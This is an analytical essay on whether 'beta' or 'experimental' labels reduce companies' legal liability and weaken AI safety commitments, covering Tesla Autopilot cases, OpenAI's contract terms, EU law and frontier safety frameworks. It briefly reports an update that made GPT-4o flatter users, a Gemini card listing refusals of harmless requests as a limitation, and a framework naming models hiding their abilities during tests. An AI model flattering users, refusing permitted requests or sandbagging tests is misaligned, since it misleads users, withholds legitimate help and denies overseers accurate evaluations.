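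Knowledge also does not always lead to more blame. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, participants' ratings of how far the developer could have foreseen the outcome differed between scenarios, but how much they blamed the developer did not detectably change.

*Don't Let an AI Failure Harm Your Brand* (De Freitas, 2025) reports that people place more blame on companies that overstate what their AI can do. A boastful promise about the next version might attract this extra blame even if a modest label might help a company avoid it, so an experiment should test labels and promises separately.

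### An experiment that would isolate the effect

Suppose every participant reads about a self-employed cleaner who asks a company's tax chatbot whether she has to file a certain form. The chatbot wrongly answers no, and she has to pay a $2,000 penalty. The sign-up page calls the chatbot a "beta version" for half the participants and a "finished version" for the other half. After the failure, half of each group reads a company statement promising that the next version will be much more accurate, and the rest read a statement of the same length with no such promise. Participants are randomly assigned to the four resulting groups, whose reading materials differ only in the label and the promise.

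Participants would then say how willing they are to use the chatbot, how much they blame it and the company, and how much of the $2,000 the company should pay. They should rate blame for the chatbot and the company on separate scales, because if the shares had to add up to 100 per cent, blaming one more would mean blaming the other less. Later, they could say how much they blame the cleaner and whether they think the company knew about the risk.

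| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| "Beta" increases willingness to use the chatbot and changes nothing else | The label helps to keep users but doesn't protect the company from blame |
| "Beta" reduces blame on the chatbot only | People are more patient with the machine but still hold the company responsible |
| "Beta" reduces blame on the company but not the payment | People think better of the company and still want it to pay |
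| "Beta" reduces both blame on the company and the payment | The label works as an excuse, at the cleaner's expense |
| "Beta" increases blame on the company, and more people think it knew of the risk | People treat the warning as evidence against the company |
| The promise reduces blame and the payment under both labels | Talk of future improvement works as an excuse even for a finished product |
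| The promise reduces them only under "beta" | People accept the promise only if they already think the product is unfinished |

The researchers would need about 800 participants for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a small effect of either the label or the promise, where "small" means a fifth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how much answers vary). They would need about 3,100 to have the same chance of detecting a difference of that size between the promise's effects under the two labels. If a large study found no differences, any effect in this kind of case would probably be too small to matter much.

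The label "finished" may itself increase blame, because it sounds like a guarantee. A fifth group that sees no label would show whether "beta" lowers blame or "finished" raises it. The researchers should also repeat the experiment with a more serious injury and with a victim who never used the chatbot, since people may excuse a beta for a tax penalty but not for a medical emergency. Even then, the answers would only show what people think the cleaner should receive. Any compensation she could recover would depend on the terms she accepted when she signed up and on how a court read them.

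## How courts and contracts treat beta labels and unfulfilled promises

Most people accept an AI company's terms with a click when they sign up. If those terms treat beta services differently from finished ones, the beta label can reduce what a customer may claim without a judge having to decide whether the product was really unfinished.

### Beta services in contracts

OpenAI's *Service terms* (updated 13 November 2026) have a separate section for services offered "on an alpha, preview, early access, or beta basis". Customers get these services "as-is", for testing and evaluation. OpenAI does not promise that they will be free of errors or keep customers' content secure. For these services, it also withdraws its indemnities, which are promises to cover the cost of other people's claims against a customer. Several of its finished services include an indemnity for business customers against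 claims that the output infringes copyright.

The label matters even more in OpenAI's agreement with business customers. In the May 2025 version, OpenAI warrants that its services will work broadly as their documentation describes, and it caps its liability for most claims at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. For beta services, it accepts "no liability" and adds "use at your own risk". Suppose a company that has paid $60,000 over the past year directly loses $200,000 because a service fails to work as documented. It could claim up to $60,000 if the service was finished, but nothing under the contract if it was a beta. ConductAtlas' *No liability for Beta Services* (2026), a record from a service that tracks companies' terms, shows the same sentence about beta services in a version dated 1 January 2026.

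Such clauses can be reasonable, because a business may decide that early access to a new feature is worth the risk, and OpenAI tells customers that beta services may be less reliable and have not gone through the same security measures and audits as its other services. But OpenAI chooses which services to call beta, and its definition includes no test or deadline for leaving that status. A service could stay in beta for years, as New York's chatbot did, and its customers would go without the usual protections the whole time.

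Courts don't enforce every exclusion. OpenAI disclaims warranties only as far as the law allows, and the law often restricts what a company can exclude. In Britain, for example, a business can't use a contract term to avoid liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence.

A contract also normally binds only the people who agreed to it. Suppose a property manager uses a beta AI agent from OpenAI to control a building's heating, and a fault injures a tenant. The tenant never accepted OpenAI's terms, so those terms don't stop her from suing OpenAI or the property manager for negligence. She would still have to prove that one of them was careless and that this caused her injury. The contract may affect who finally pays, because OpenAI's business customers agree to cover certain claims by outsiders, including claims about applications the customers have built. If the tenant won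 against OpenAI, the company might be able to recover the money from the property manager.

### When praise or a forecast creates liability

Companies also make statements outside their contracts, in advertisements, interviews and calls with investors. US courts don't hold a company liable for *puffery*, which is praise too vague for a reasonable person to rely on. If a company advertised "the best chatbot system on the globe", a phrase New York's mayor used, the claim would probably count as puffery, since nobody could establish which chatbot is best. A claim that a car has all the hardware it needs to drive itself is less likely to count, because engineers can test it.

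A *forward-looking statement* is about future plans or performance. Under the US Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, a company can defeat a shareholder's suit over such a statement if it identified the statement as forward-looking and added meaningful warnings about what might make the forecast wrong. It can also defeat the suit if the statement was too unimportant to matter to a reasonable investor, or if the shareholder fails to prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false or misleading. PE Corporation's list of risks, which began with "early stage of operations", was an example of such warnings.

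This protection doesn't cover statements about the present, so "our cars will drive themselves next year" may qualify while "our cars already have the hardware" does not. It also applies only to private suits under securities law, so a company can't use it against an injured pedestrian or a customer who wants a refund.

### Tesla's promises to shareholders

Tesla sells two driver-assistance products that have led to many lawsuits. Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car ahead. Full Self-Driving does more and costs thousands of dollars extra. Despite the names, drivers have to supervise both. Since 2016, Tesla has told customers that its new cars have the hardware for full self-driving and that software updates will supply the rest.

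Some Tesla shareholders alleged that Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, had propped up the share price with false statements about Autopilot, including an assurance that drivers would be able to "go to sleep" in their cars by 2020. Graf (2024) reported in *Tesla Defeats Investor Lawsuit Over Musk's Autopilot Marketing* that Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín dismissed their suit on 30 September 2024. She found that some statements concerned future plans and that others weren't necessarily false. The shareholders had stressed how closely Musk managed the company, but they hadn't identified anything he knew that made his statements misleading.

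In her September ruling, the judge did not find that Tesla had kept its promises, and she left the case open by giving the shareholders until 30 October to file an improved complaint. At the time, according to Graf, federal prosecutors and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, were investigating what Tesla had told the public.

### Tesla's promises to customers

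Tesla customers complained that they had paid for self-driving that never arrived. One Californian paid an extra $8,000 after Tesla claimed that its cars had the hardware for self-driving and that one would drive itself across the country within about a year. Tesla asked the court to dismiss the customers' case in 2022. Electrek's *Tesla on self-driving claims* reported that the company argued that "mere failure to realize a long-term, aspirational goal is not fraud". Tesla also said it had constantly improved the software, had warned that regulators might be slow to approve self-driving, and had never promised the public a specific date.

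Tesla was right that sincerely trying to do something and failing isn't fraud, but that doesn't excuse a false statement about what the customer is buying today. The court dismissed the breach of warranty claims and sent one group of customers to arbitration, a private alternative to court that they had agreed to by contract. It let the fraud and negligence claims continue.

The next dispute was over whether customers could sue together. Law professor Rebecca Tushnet's *class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case* describes how Judge Rita Lin certified a limited class in August 2025, which let one customer represent many others in California. The hardware claim had been on Tesla's website for nearly eight years. Tesla has no independent dealers, so Lin thought it reasonable to infer that almost everyone who spent thousands of dollars on the package would have read the company's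 description of it. She did not certify a class over the cross-country drive because Musk had mentioned it only a few times and the posts had got little attention.

Tesla pointed to disclaimers on its website, which said self-driving features would need validation and regulatory approval, and in its manuals, which described the technology as assistance for a driver. Lin answered that a customer could believe both that the car had the right hardware and that the feature would have to wait for approval. The manuals covered what the car could currently do, but the customers were complaining about what Tesla said the hardware would make possible. A handful of customers had taken the hardware claim as puffery, but Lin held that this didn't settle the matter because the legal test is how a reasonable consumer would understand the claim.

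Under this reasoning, if a company falsely claims that its product already contains everything needed to finish it, calling the product unfinished does not correct that claim.

Tesla appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for California and other western states, arguing that there was no proof that every class member had seen the hardware claim (Law360, *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*). Three judges agreed and threw out the class certification on 16 October 2026 because there were too many individual questions about what buyers had seen before they paid (Claims Journal, *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla’s Self-Driving Claims*, 2026). The customers have asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case (Law360, *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*).

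The Ninth Circuit did not decide whether Tesla's claims were true. The case is still pending, and the customer who brought it can continue on his own behalf. But the loss of the class action could save Tesla a great deal of money. Few people will pay lawyers and expert witnesses to pursue $8,000 against a large company, so most customers might get nothing even if Tesla misled them. Tesla's success had little to do with the technology being at an early stage, since a company accused of lying about a finished product could have made the same objection.

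### The Key Largo crash

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S with Autopilot on near his home in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. The SUV struck two people standing beside it, who had not bought a Tesla or accepted the company's warnings. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

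Angulo and Benavides Leon's estate sued Tesla in the case known as *Benavides v. Tesla*. Tesla turned down an offer to settle for $60 million, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical 243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026). In August 2025 a federal jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible for the crash and Tesla 33 per cent. The jurors valued the losses at $129 million in total, of which Tesla owed its share:

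0.33 × $129 million = $42.57 million

McGee had already settled with the victims. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant and are added to compensation for the loss. Tesla's 33 per cent share did not reduce that sum, so Tesla owed about $243 million in total.

It mattered that the victims were bystanders, because a driver who ignores a warning may lose a claim that a bystander can win. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that in the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, the plaintiff was a driver who had been drinking, and the jury did not blame Tesla. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* points out that in most states, McGee would have recovered nothing if he had been the injured party and a jury had found him 67 per cent at fault.

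### The beta label and the warnings

The word "beta" played only a small part in the Key Largo case. Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps the car in its lane, came with a beta message. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) records that Mary Cummings, an expert for the victims, conceded that she had no scientific study or data to support an opinion that this message or the name "Autopilot" confused users.

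Tesla didn't use the label as its defence either. When it asked the judge to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) relied on its more specific warnings. Drivers had to accept Autosteer's limitations before first using it, and each time they turned it on, they saw a message to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. McGee had received an audible alert and four visual warnings in the 75 seconds before the crash. He admitted that watching the road was his responsibility.

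These warnings were much more informative than a "beta" label would have been, but Tesla's design weakened them. The manual restricted Autosteer to highways and limited-access roads, yet the software let McGee use it on an unlit rural road. In the three months he had owned the car, it had recorded 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving, each of which locked him out of Autopilot. He often pulled over, put the car in park, and resumed driving with Autopilot on. *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (Stempel, 2025) reported that Judge Beth Bloom let the jury consider whether Tesla had failed to warn drivers, partly because the risks might be hard to find in a manual on the car's touchscreen.

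### The marketing

Three years before the crash, Tesla had claimed in a video that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". There was no evidence that McGee had seen the video, and he didn't think Musk's statements had affected his decision to buy the car. Before the trial, Bloom dismissed a claim that Tesla had negligently misrepresented its technology.

The jury heard about the marketing anyway, because Florida law judges a design partly by how safe an ordinary consumer would expect it to be. A company's public statements can shape those expectations even if a particular driver never heard them. Bloom excluded statements that were clearly forward-looking or aspirational but allowed those about Autopilot in general. Tesla complained that the victims' lawyers repeatedly ignored this limit. Bloom later ruled that the lawyers couldn't use Musk's statements to justify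 punitive damages. McGee hadn't heard the statements, so they hadn't caused the crash.

Marketing was more central to a California case about a February 2023 crash, in which a Model S on Autopilot hit a fire engine, killing the driver and seriously injuring his brother. According to the Chinese news report *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (IT之家, 2026), a judge let a fraud claim proceed in May 2025, finding the name "Autopilot" misleading and ruling that Musk's statements could support a lawsuit. Tesla settled in September 2026 for an undisclosed sum. IT之家 attributes the settlement to that ruling but notes that Tesla has often settled such cases shortly before trial, so the ruling may not have been the reason.

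### "No car of its time could have prevented it"

Tesla argued that no vehicle in the world could have prevented the 2019 Key Largo crash. This argument rests on how far the whole industry had developed, and Florida law gives it some weight because jurors in design-defect cases must consider the state of scientific and technical knowledge when the company made the product, not when the injury happened.

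The victims' lawyers had three main criticisms of the design: the car hadn't braked for the SUV, Tesla hadn't restricted Autopilot to suitable roads, and the system did too little to make drivers pay attention. Tesla's argument is strongest on braking. It said that automatic braking systems in 2019 reacted only to the rear of a vehicle ahead in the same lane, and that McGee was pressing the accelerator. Tesla also tested leading 2019 cars and found that none would have avoided the collision.

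The argument is weaker on the other two criticisms. By Tesla's account, one car sold in 2019, the Cadillac CT6, restricted its system to approved roads, and four cars used a camera to check whether the driver was watching. Tesla replied that the Cadillac had a different kind of system, designed for hands-free driving, and that a few unusual cars do not set the standard for an industry. That is a reasonable point about industry custom, but those cars show that the safeguards were technically possible. Marquette Law School reads the verdict as a sign that the jury accepted the criticisms about roads and attention, though the verdict doesn't show which criticisms persuaded the jurors.

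The car had detected the parked SUV. Tesla explained that this happened in "shadow mode", which collects data for developing future features and can't brake or steer. Tesla had good reason to keep this mode separate from the car's controls, because an untested braking feature might stop the car for an obstacle that wasn't there. But people near public roads faced the risks of the current system while Tesla used data from cars on those roads to develop a safer one.

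Tesla also warned that large verdicts would discourage companies from introducing safety features and so lead to more deaths in the long run. This is promissory framing, though excessive damages could well have that effect. But a company that never pays for the injuries its product causes has less reason to prevent them, and the verdict did not require Tesla to stop selling Autopilot.

A Florida appeal court was more receptive to such arguments in *Tesla v. Banner*, another case about a fatal Autopilot crash. In 2025 it refused to let the victim's estate seek punitive damages, reasoning that Autopilot was "state-of-the-art", met industry standards and came with repeated warnings. Bloom thought the Key Largo case was different because it included evidence that Tesla knew of the dangers and that Tesla and other manufacturers could have avoided them.

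In February 2026 Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, Insurance Journal reported. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, where the case is pending. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby, filed a brief in July urging the court to reject any duty to adopt safety features that aren't standard in the industry. The same day, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to overturn the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages, arguing that excessive awards hold back useful innovation (快科技, *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决*, 2026).

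Tesla's 33 per cent share could still substantially reduce the punitive damages. Florida normally caps them at three times the compensation. Tesla wants the cap applied to the $42.57 million it owes, which would limit punitive damages to $127.71 million. Applying the cap to the full $129 million would raise the limit to $387 million, well above the $200 million the jury awarded.

### The development risk defence in Europe

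Under EU law, someone injured by a defective product can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. But in most member states, the manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available when it put the product into circulation. Lawyers call this the *development risk defence*.

In 1997 the EU's Court of Justice held that the relevant knowledge for this defence is the most advanced that was accessible at the time, regardless of what the manufacturer knew or what was customary in its industry. An argument like Tesla's, that no other car could have stopped, would therefore not be enough for the defence, because someone could have known about the problem even if no manufacturer had solved it. The same argument might still help a manufacturer dispute that the product was defective.

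AI developers could find the defence hard to use for faults that researchers have known about for years, such as language models making up answers. A new kind of failure might qualify if even the most advanced testing methods of the time would have missed it.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive replaces the 1985 rules for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A company places a product on the market when it first supplies it in the EU in the course of business, even free of charge, so a free public beta can count. The directive also bars companies from excluding this liability by contract, so a "use at your own risk" term would not defeat an injured person's claim under it, even if that person had accepted the term.

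Under the new directive, a manufacturer that keeps control of its software through updates can remain responsible for defects that arise after release, whereas older law focused on when the product left the factory. It can't escape liability by showing that the product was safe on release if an update made it dangerous, or if the manufacturer failed to supply an update needed to keep it safe. The development risk defence also takes account of what people could have discovered while the product was still under the manufacturer's control. Judges deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after release, so a company that advertises a system as "still learning" may be liable for the effects of that learning.

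A court can't find a product defective merely because a better version came out later, so a company can release an improvement without admitting that the old version was unsafe. This protection matters for iterative deployment, which would suffer if every correction became evidence against the developer.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of certain data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, which is the only harm many chatbot failures cause. The self-employed cleaner who paid a $2,000 penalty because of a tax chatbot would need another legal basis for her claim, such as contract or negligence, where a beta clause might matter again.

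### Research and real-world tests under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates how companies develop and sell AI, and its penalties go to public authorities, not to victims. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a company places a system on the market or puts it into service. A laboratory can therefore test a risky model internally without meeting the Act's requirements for products. This exclusion took effect on 2 February 2025 with the Act's other general provisions.

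A company can't extend this exclusion to a public release by calling it a research preview, because the exclusion depends on whether the company has supplied the system for use. Under the Act, testing in real-world conditions also falls outside the exclusion.

Separate rules apply to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan, when they are tested on people before release. The developer must submit a test plan to a national authority and get its approval, although silence for 30 days normally counts as approval. The test may last six months and can be extended once for another six. Participants must generally give informed consent, and they can withdraw at any time. The developer must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions, must report serious incidents, and remains liable for any damage.

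These conditions are more like those of a medical trial than a typical software beta. The time limit is especially useful because it prevents a test from becoming permanent. The Act's testing rules probably would not have covered a bot like New York's, though, because the list of high-risk uses doesn't include general information for businesses.

The real-world testing rules have applied since 2 August 2026. Most requirements for high-risk systems on the market were due to start the same day, but in 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Until then, developers can release a high-risk system without meeting the postponed requirements, so they have less reason to use the supervised testing route.

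### Where labels have helped defendants

A beta label helps a company most clearly in a legal dispute with a business customer who has accepted terms like OpenAI's, because the label triggers an exclusion in those terms and the customer has to find a law that overrides it. Talking about future plans has also helped a company against shareholders, who had to show that Musk's statements were false and that he had reason to know it.

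Beta labels and promises of improvement have worked less well against people who say a company misdescribed its current product, or who never chose to use it. Judge Lin did not accept that Tesla's disclaimers made the hardware claim unimportant, and two people standing by the road won a verdict despite Tesla's warnings to McGee. That verdict may be overturned on appeal. If the Eleventh Circuit holds that a manufacturer need not adopt safeguards that are still rare in its industry, early-stage products would become much easier to defend in court, even against claims by bystanders.

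Most of these rulings concern one carmaker, Tesla. Courts have decades of experience with car crashes but much less with chatbots, whose mistakes often cost people money without injuring them. Tesla has also settled many cases on confidential terms, so outsiders cannot tell whether a beta label or a promise of improvement reduced what the victims received.

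## Whether experimental status weakens safety commitments

Since 2023 the leading AI companies have promised governments that they will test their most powerful models for dangerous abilities, report the results and hold back any model they can't make safe. Many of these promises take effect at an event such as "deployment" or a "public release", and in practice the company decides whether that event has happened. It may be able to put off its obligations by calling a release experimental. In the spring of 2025 Google gave that label as its reason for not publishing safety information.

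### Gemini 2.5 Pro

On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental to the public and announced that it beat rival models on standard tests by "meaningful margins". It did not publish a model card, the document in which a developer describes how it built a model and tested it, including for safety. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, noted that the word "safety" did not appear in the announcement. Within days Google had extended the model to hundreds of millions of free users, writing that it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap".

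Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, said on 3 April that the release had no model card because it was "experimental". In TIME's later summary of her account, Doshi said that Google had already run safety tests, that it used experimental releases to release a model in a limited way, collect feedback and improve it, and that it would publish the card at the production launch. On 2 April, a spokesperson had told Fortune that a report was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*).

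The first model card appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the release. By then Google was offering a "Preview" version, which the campaign group PauseAI describes as essentially the same model as the experimental one. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) supports that description, because its performance scores came from the experimental version and dated from March. Google also wrote in the card that it had done its safety evaluations before release, so it could probably have published most of this information on the first day.

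The card contained little about safety. It gave five automated comparisons with an older Gemini model and listed the new model's main safety limitations as refusing harmless requests and sounding "preachy". Google had also tested for dangerous capabilities but gave no results. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called the documentation "meager". He wrote on X that either Google hadn't finished its safety tests or it had a new policy of withholding the results until a full release (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*).

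On 28 April Google published a fuller, 17-page document, in which it concluded that the model had improved significantly in areas including hacking but had not reached a dangerous level. Google mentioned outside testers but did not name them. The results were reassuring, and nobody has shown that the delay hurt anyone. But for nearly five weeks, people were using the model with only Google's assurance that it was safe.

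On 29 August, in an open letter released by PauseAI, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its international promises. They wrote that the experimental label "does not absolve Google of its safety obligations". Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that the UK government's AI Security Institute had checked Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also told TIME that the institute had received the model only after the public release.

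### What Google had promised

Google made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, although some press reports date the summit to February. AGORA's archived copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered paragraphs. Paragraph I requires companies to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate". Paragraph VII requires them to be open about how they carry out the commitments, unless this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a disproportionate degree. Paragraph VIII requires them to explain how outsiders such as governments are involved in assessing risks, "if at all".

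The commitments make no exception for experimental releases. They cover any general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most advanced ones, and Google advertised Gemini 2.5 Pro as such a model. But they don't define "deploying" or set a deadline for reporting, so Google's reply is easier to defend than its critics suggest. Google said it had tested the model before release, which paragraph I requires, and under the words "as appropriate" it could decide whether the British institute should see the model first.

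Google's position is weakest on paragraph VIII. Reporters asked in April whether government testers had examined the model, and Google avoided the question for more than four months. PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* calls this an explicit violation, but says the late card broke only the spirit of paragraph I. Google's silence hardly counts as an explanation, though Google could argue that paragraph VIII allows a general one and doesn't require one for every model. The fairest judgement is probably that Google kept to the letter of paragraph I and broke paragraph VIII until August. It also defeated much of the purpose of outside testing, since an institute that receives a model after release can't influence the decision to release it.

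Google had made a tighter promise to the White House in July 2023. It agreed to report on "all new significant model public releases" within a defined scope, and to include the safety tests it had run. The same wording appears in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the version a second group of companies signed that September. Google's release of 25 March was plainly public, regardless of the label the company gave it.

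The scope of the July version is less clear, because it covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". In Google's own comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro led on most tests but trailed Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on a software engineering test (63.8 per cent against 70.3) and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 on factual questions (52.9 against 62.5). Someone could therefore argue that it wasn't more powerful overall. Google doesn't seem to have tried this argument, which would have fit poorly with its advertising. The White House text has no deadline either, but a promise to report on each release means little if the company may wait until it calls a version finished.

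Companies also skip or delay safety reports without calling a model experimental. OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1 in April 2025, saying it was "not a frontier model", although it also advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than an earlier model that it had tested for serious risks. OpenAI published a safety report for its Deep Research tool 22 days after release, the same delay as for Google's first model card. So Google might have been slow without the "experimental" label, but it could cite the label publicly as a reason for the delay.

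The British lawmakers asked Google to define deployment as the moment a model becomes publicly accessible (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). Under that definition, the name of the release would not matter, much as the EU's AI Act applies based on whether a company has supplied a system, not what the company calls it. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, similarly treats making a model available to others as deployment, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A company might claim that exception for an experimental release, but it would struggle to show that evaluation was the main purpose of giving a model to hundreds of millions of people.

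### Safety policies that were themselves unfinished

At Seoul the companies also agreed to publish safety frameworks, which are policies on how they will identify and control severe risks. They reserved the right to change their approach as the science develops, provided they publish the changes and their reasons. Whether a revision breaks the commitment therefore depends on what the company changed and whether it explained why.

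OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and labelled it a beta. The company promised to rate its most advanced models from low to critical on four risks: cyberattacks, persuasion, autonomy, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It would release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was medium or lower, and continue developing one only if that risk was high or lower.

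In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the beta version of the policy. Kahn and Nolan reported that the company would no longer assess persuasion before release, and that it would consider shipping a model with a "critical risk" if a competitor had already released a similar one. The conditions for this exception included announcing the change publicly and keeping safeguards stronger than the competitor's. The new version also described autonomy more precisely, listing separate dangers such as a model hiding its abilities during tests. Some experts praised OpenAI for clarifying its release rules, while others were alarmed. Both reactions were reasonable, because the rules were clearer but also looser when a rival had released first, which is when a company is under the most pressure to release.

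Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 had no beta label, but it left important parts undefined. It set out safety levels for increasingly dangerous models and described the safeguards for the next level, ASL-3. Anthropic promised to define the level after that, ASL-4, before it first trained a model that needed ASL-3 safeguards. Later versions did not keep that timetable. In May 2025, Anthropic still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

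Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that Version 3, which Anthropic released in February 2026, removed the company's promise to pause unilaterally. Anthropic argued that a pause by one company might not make the world safer if less careful competitors carried on. Although the revision made the policy stronger on openness by promising regular public reports on risk, it loosened the commitment that would have been hardest for Anthropic to keep. Anthropic explained the change, as the Seoul text requires. But competitors already existed in 2023, so their existence alone doesn't explain why the promise was sensible then and not in 2026.

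xAI promised more in its draft safety policy than in the final version. In the draft, published in February 2025, the month the Seoul frameworks were due, xAI set specific capability limits beyond which further measures would apply and committed to outside testing of its safeguards. It dropped those limits from the final version in August, and Stelling and colleagues found that it had also dropped the commitment to outside testing. xAI now wrote only that it "may" give outside testers or government agencies fuller versions of its publications. In July, it had released Grok 4, whose results on hacking tests exceeded the limits in the draft.

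This sequence looks bad for xAI, but it doesn't prove that the company removed the limits because Grok 4 had passed them. The limits may have been badly set, and a company can strengthen its internal practice while simplifying a public document. xAI gave no clear justification that would help outsiders tell which explanation is right. Calling the framework a draft also made the change easier to defend, since people expect drafts to change, yet xAI could still point to the draft when governments wanted to see a framework.

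OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all loosened at least one important promise, though only two of them had called their policy a beta or a draft. A company can therefore loosen a promise without having labeled it provisional. The label probably makes this easier, because critics find it harder to accuse a company of breaking a promise it had described as unfinished.

### How many promises companies kept

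In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored how well all 16 signatories had kept their commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company reports its safety evaluations. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what it promised. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs, agreed on 76 per cent of them and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

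The average score was about 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, Google scored 77, and Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, came last with 13. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, the numbers that a thief would need to copy a model. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and the average was 17 per cent. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9 per cent, but that is impossible if eleven companies scored zero and none of the other five met more than two of the three indicators.)

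A zero meant the researchers found no public evidence, so a company with excellent but secret security would score badly. Some high scores were also too generous. Most companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, in many cases because they had no models that produce either. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps sell them, but only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. This resembles voluntary schemes for reporting nanomaterials, in which few companies took on the more demanding work.

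The Seoul commitments set one deadline, which required companies to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that ten of the 16 original signatories had not publicly met every part of this promise by then. It gave six of them an F, and its highest grade was a B− for Anthropic. These grades reflect the group's own view of what a good policy contains, but whether a framework exists is easier to check. After four more companies had signed, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, showed that 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework and named six that still had none, including Mistral AI and Inflection AI.

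A published framework may still commit a company to very little. Stelling and colleagues scored those twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, mostly from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave fewer marks for phrases like "may consider" than for firm promises. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that copied the best provision on each criterion from its competitors would have scored 54 per cent, so the field's youth can't entirely explain the low scores. The gap was widest for governance practices such as internal audits and board oversight, which companies could borrow from older industries without waiting for new science.

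The researchers work for SaferAI, which helped the Emirati company G42 write the framework that came third. They disclose this and publish their reasons for every score. Anthropic's score of 34 per cent is for a version of its policy before version 3, so it doesn't apply to the current one.

None of these studies compared experimental releases with finished ones, so they can't show how often the label itself delays a safety report. Someone could find out fairly easily by listing every major model release, its label, and the number of days until the developer published safety results. The comparison would have to account for each model's capability, because companies may rush out their strongest models and also be more likely to call them previews.

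### The case for releasing in stages

*Iterative deployment* means releasing a system in stages to learn from its use and correct it. The best argument for it is that some faults appear only when many people use a system for purposes its developer didn't anticipate. No laboratory can reproduce all of those uses, so a company that tries to find every fault first will either never release its product or release it with faults it doesn't know about. If it starts with a small release, fewer people encounter those faults. The White House commitments reflect part of this argument, since the companies agreed to reward outsiders who report weaknesses that remain "even after robust red-teaming", the practice of attacking one's own system to find its faults.

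In 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in stages. It published a small version in February and three larger ones over the following nine months, and looked for signs of misuse before each step. By November it had found no strong evidence of misuse and published the full model. Critics thought the caution was exaggerated for such a weak model, but OpenAI could have stopped at any step.

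A later OpenAI release is better evidence that some faults escape testing. On 25 April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts and anger. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its automated tests and small trials with users had looked good. Users soon complained, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it. The episode supports learning from use, because public use exposed a serious fault and the company could quickly undo the change. But some of OpenAI's expert testers had said before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and the company went ahead because the test results were good. The episode therefore also shows that a company may rely on the public to find something its own staff had already noticed.

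The argument for iterative deployment justifies releasing a model before it is perfect, but not withholding the results of tests the company has already run. If anything, early users need those results more than later users do, because they are the most likely to encounter faults.
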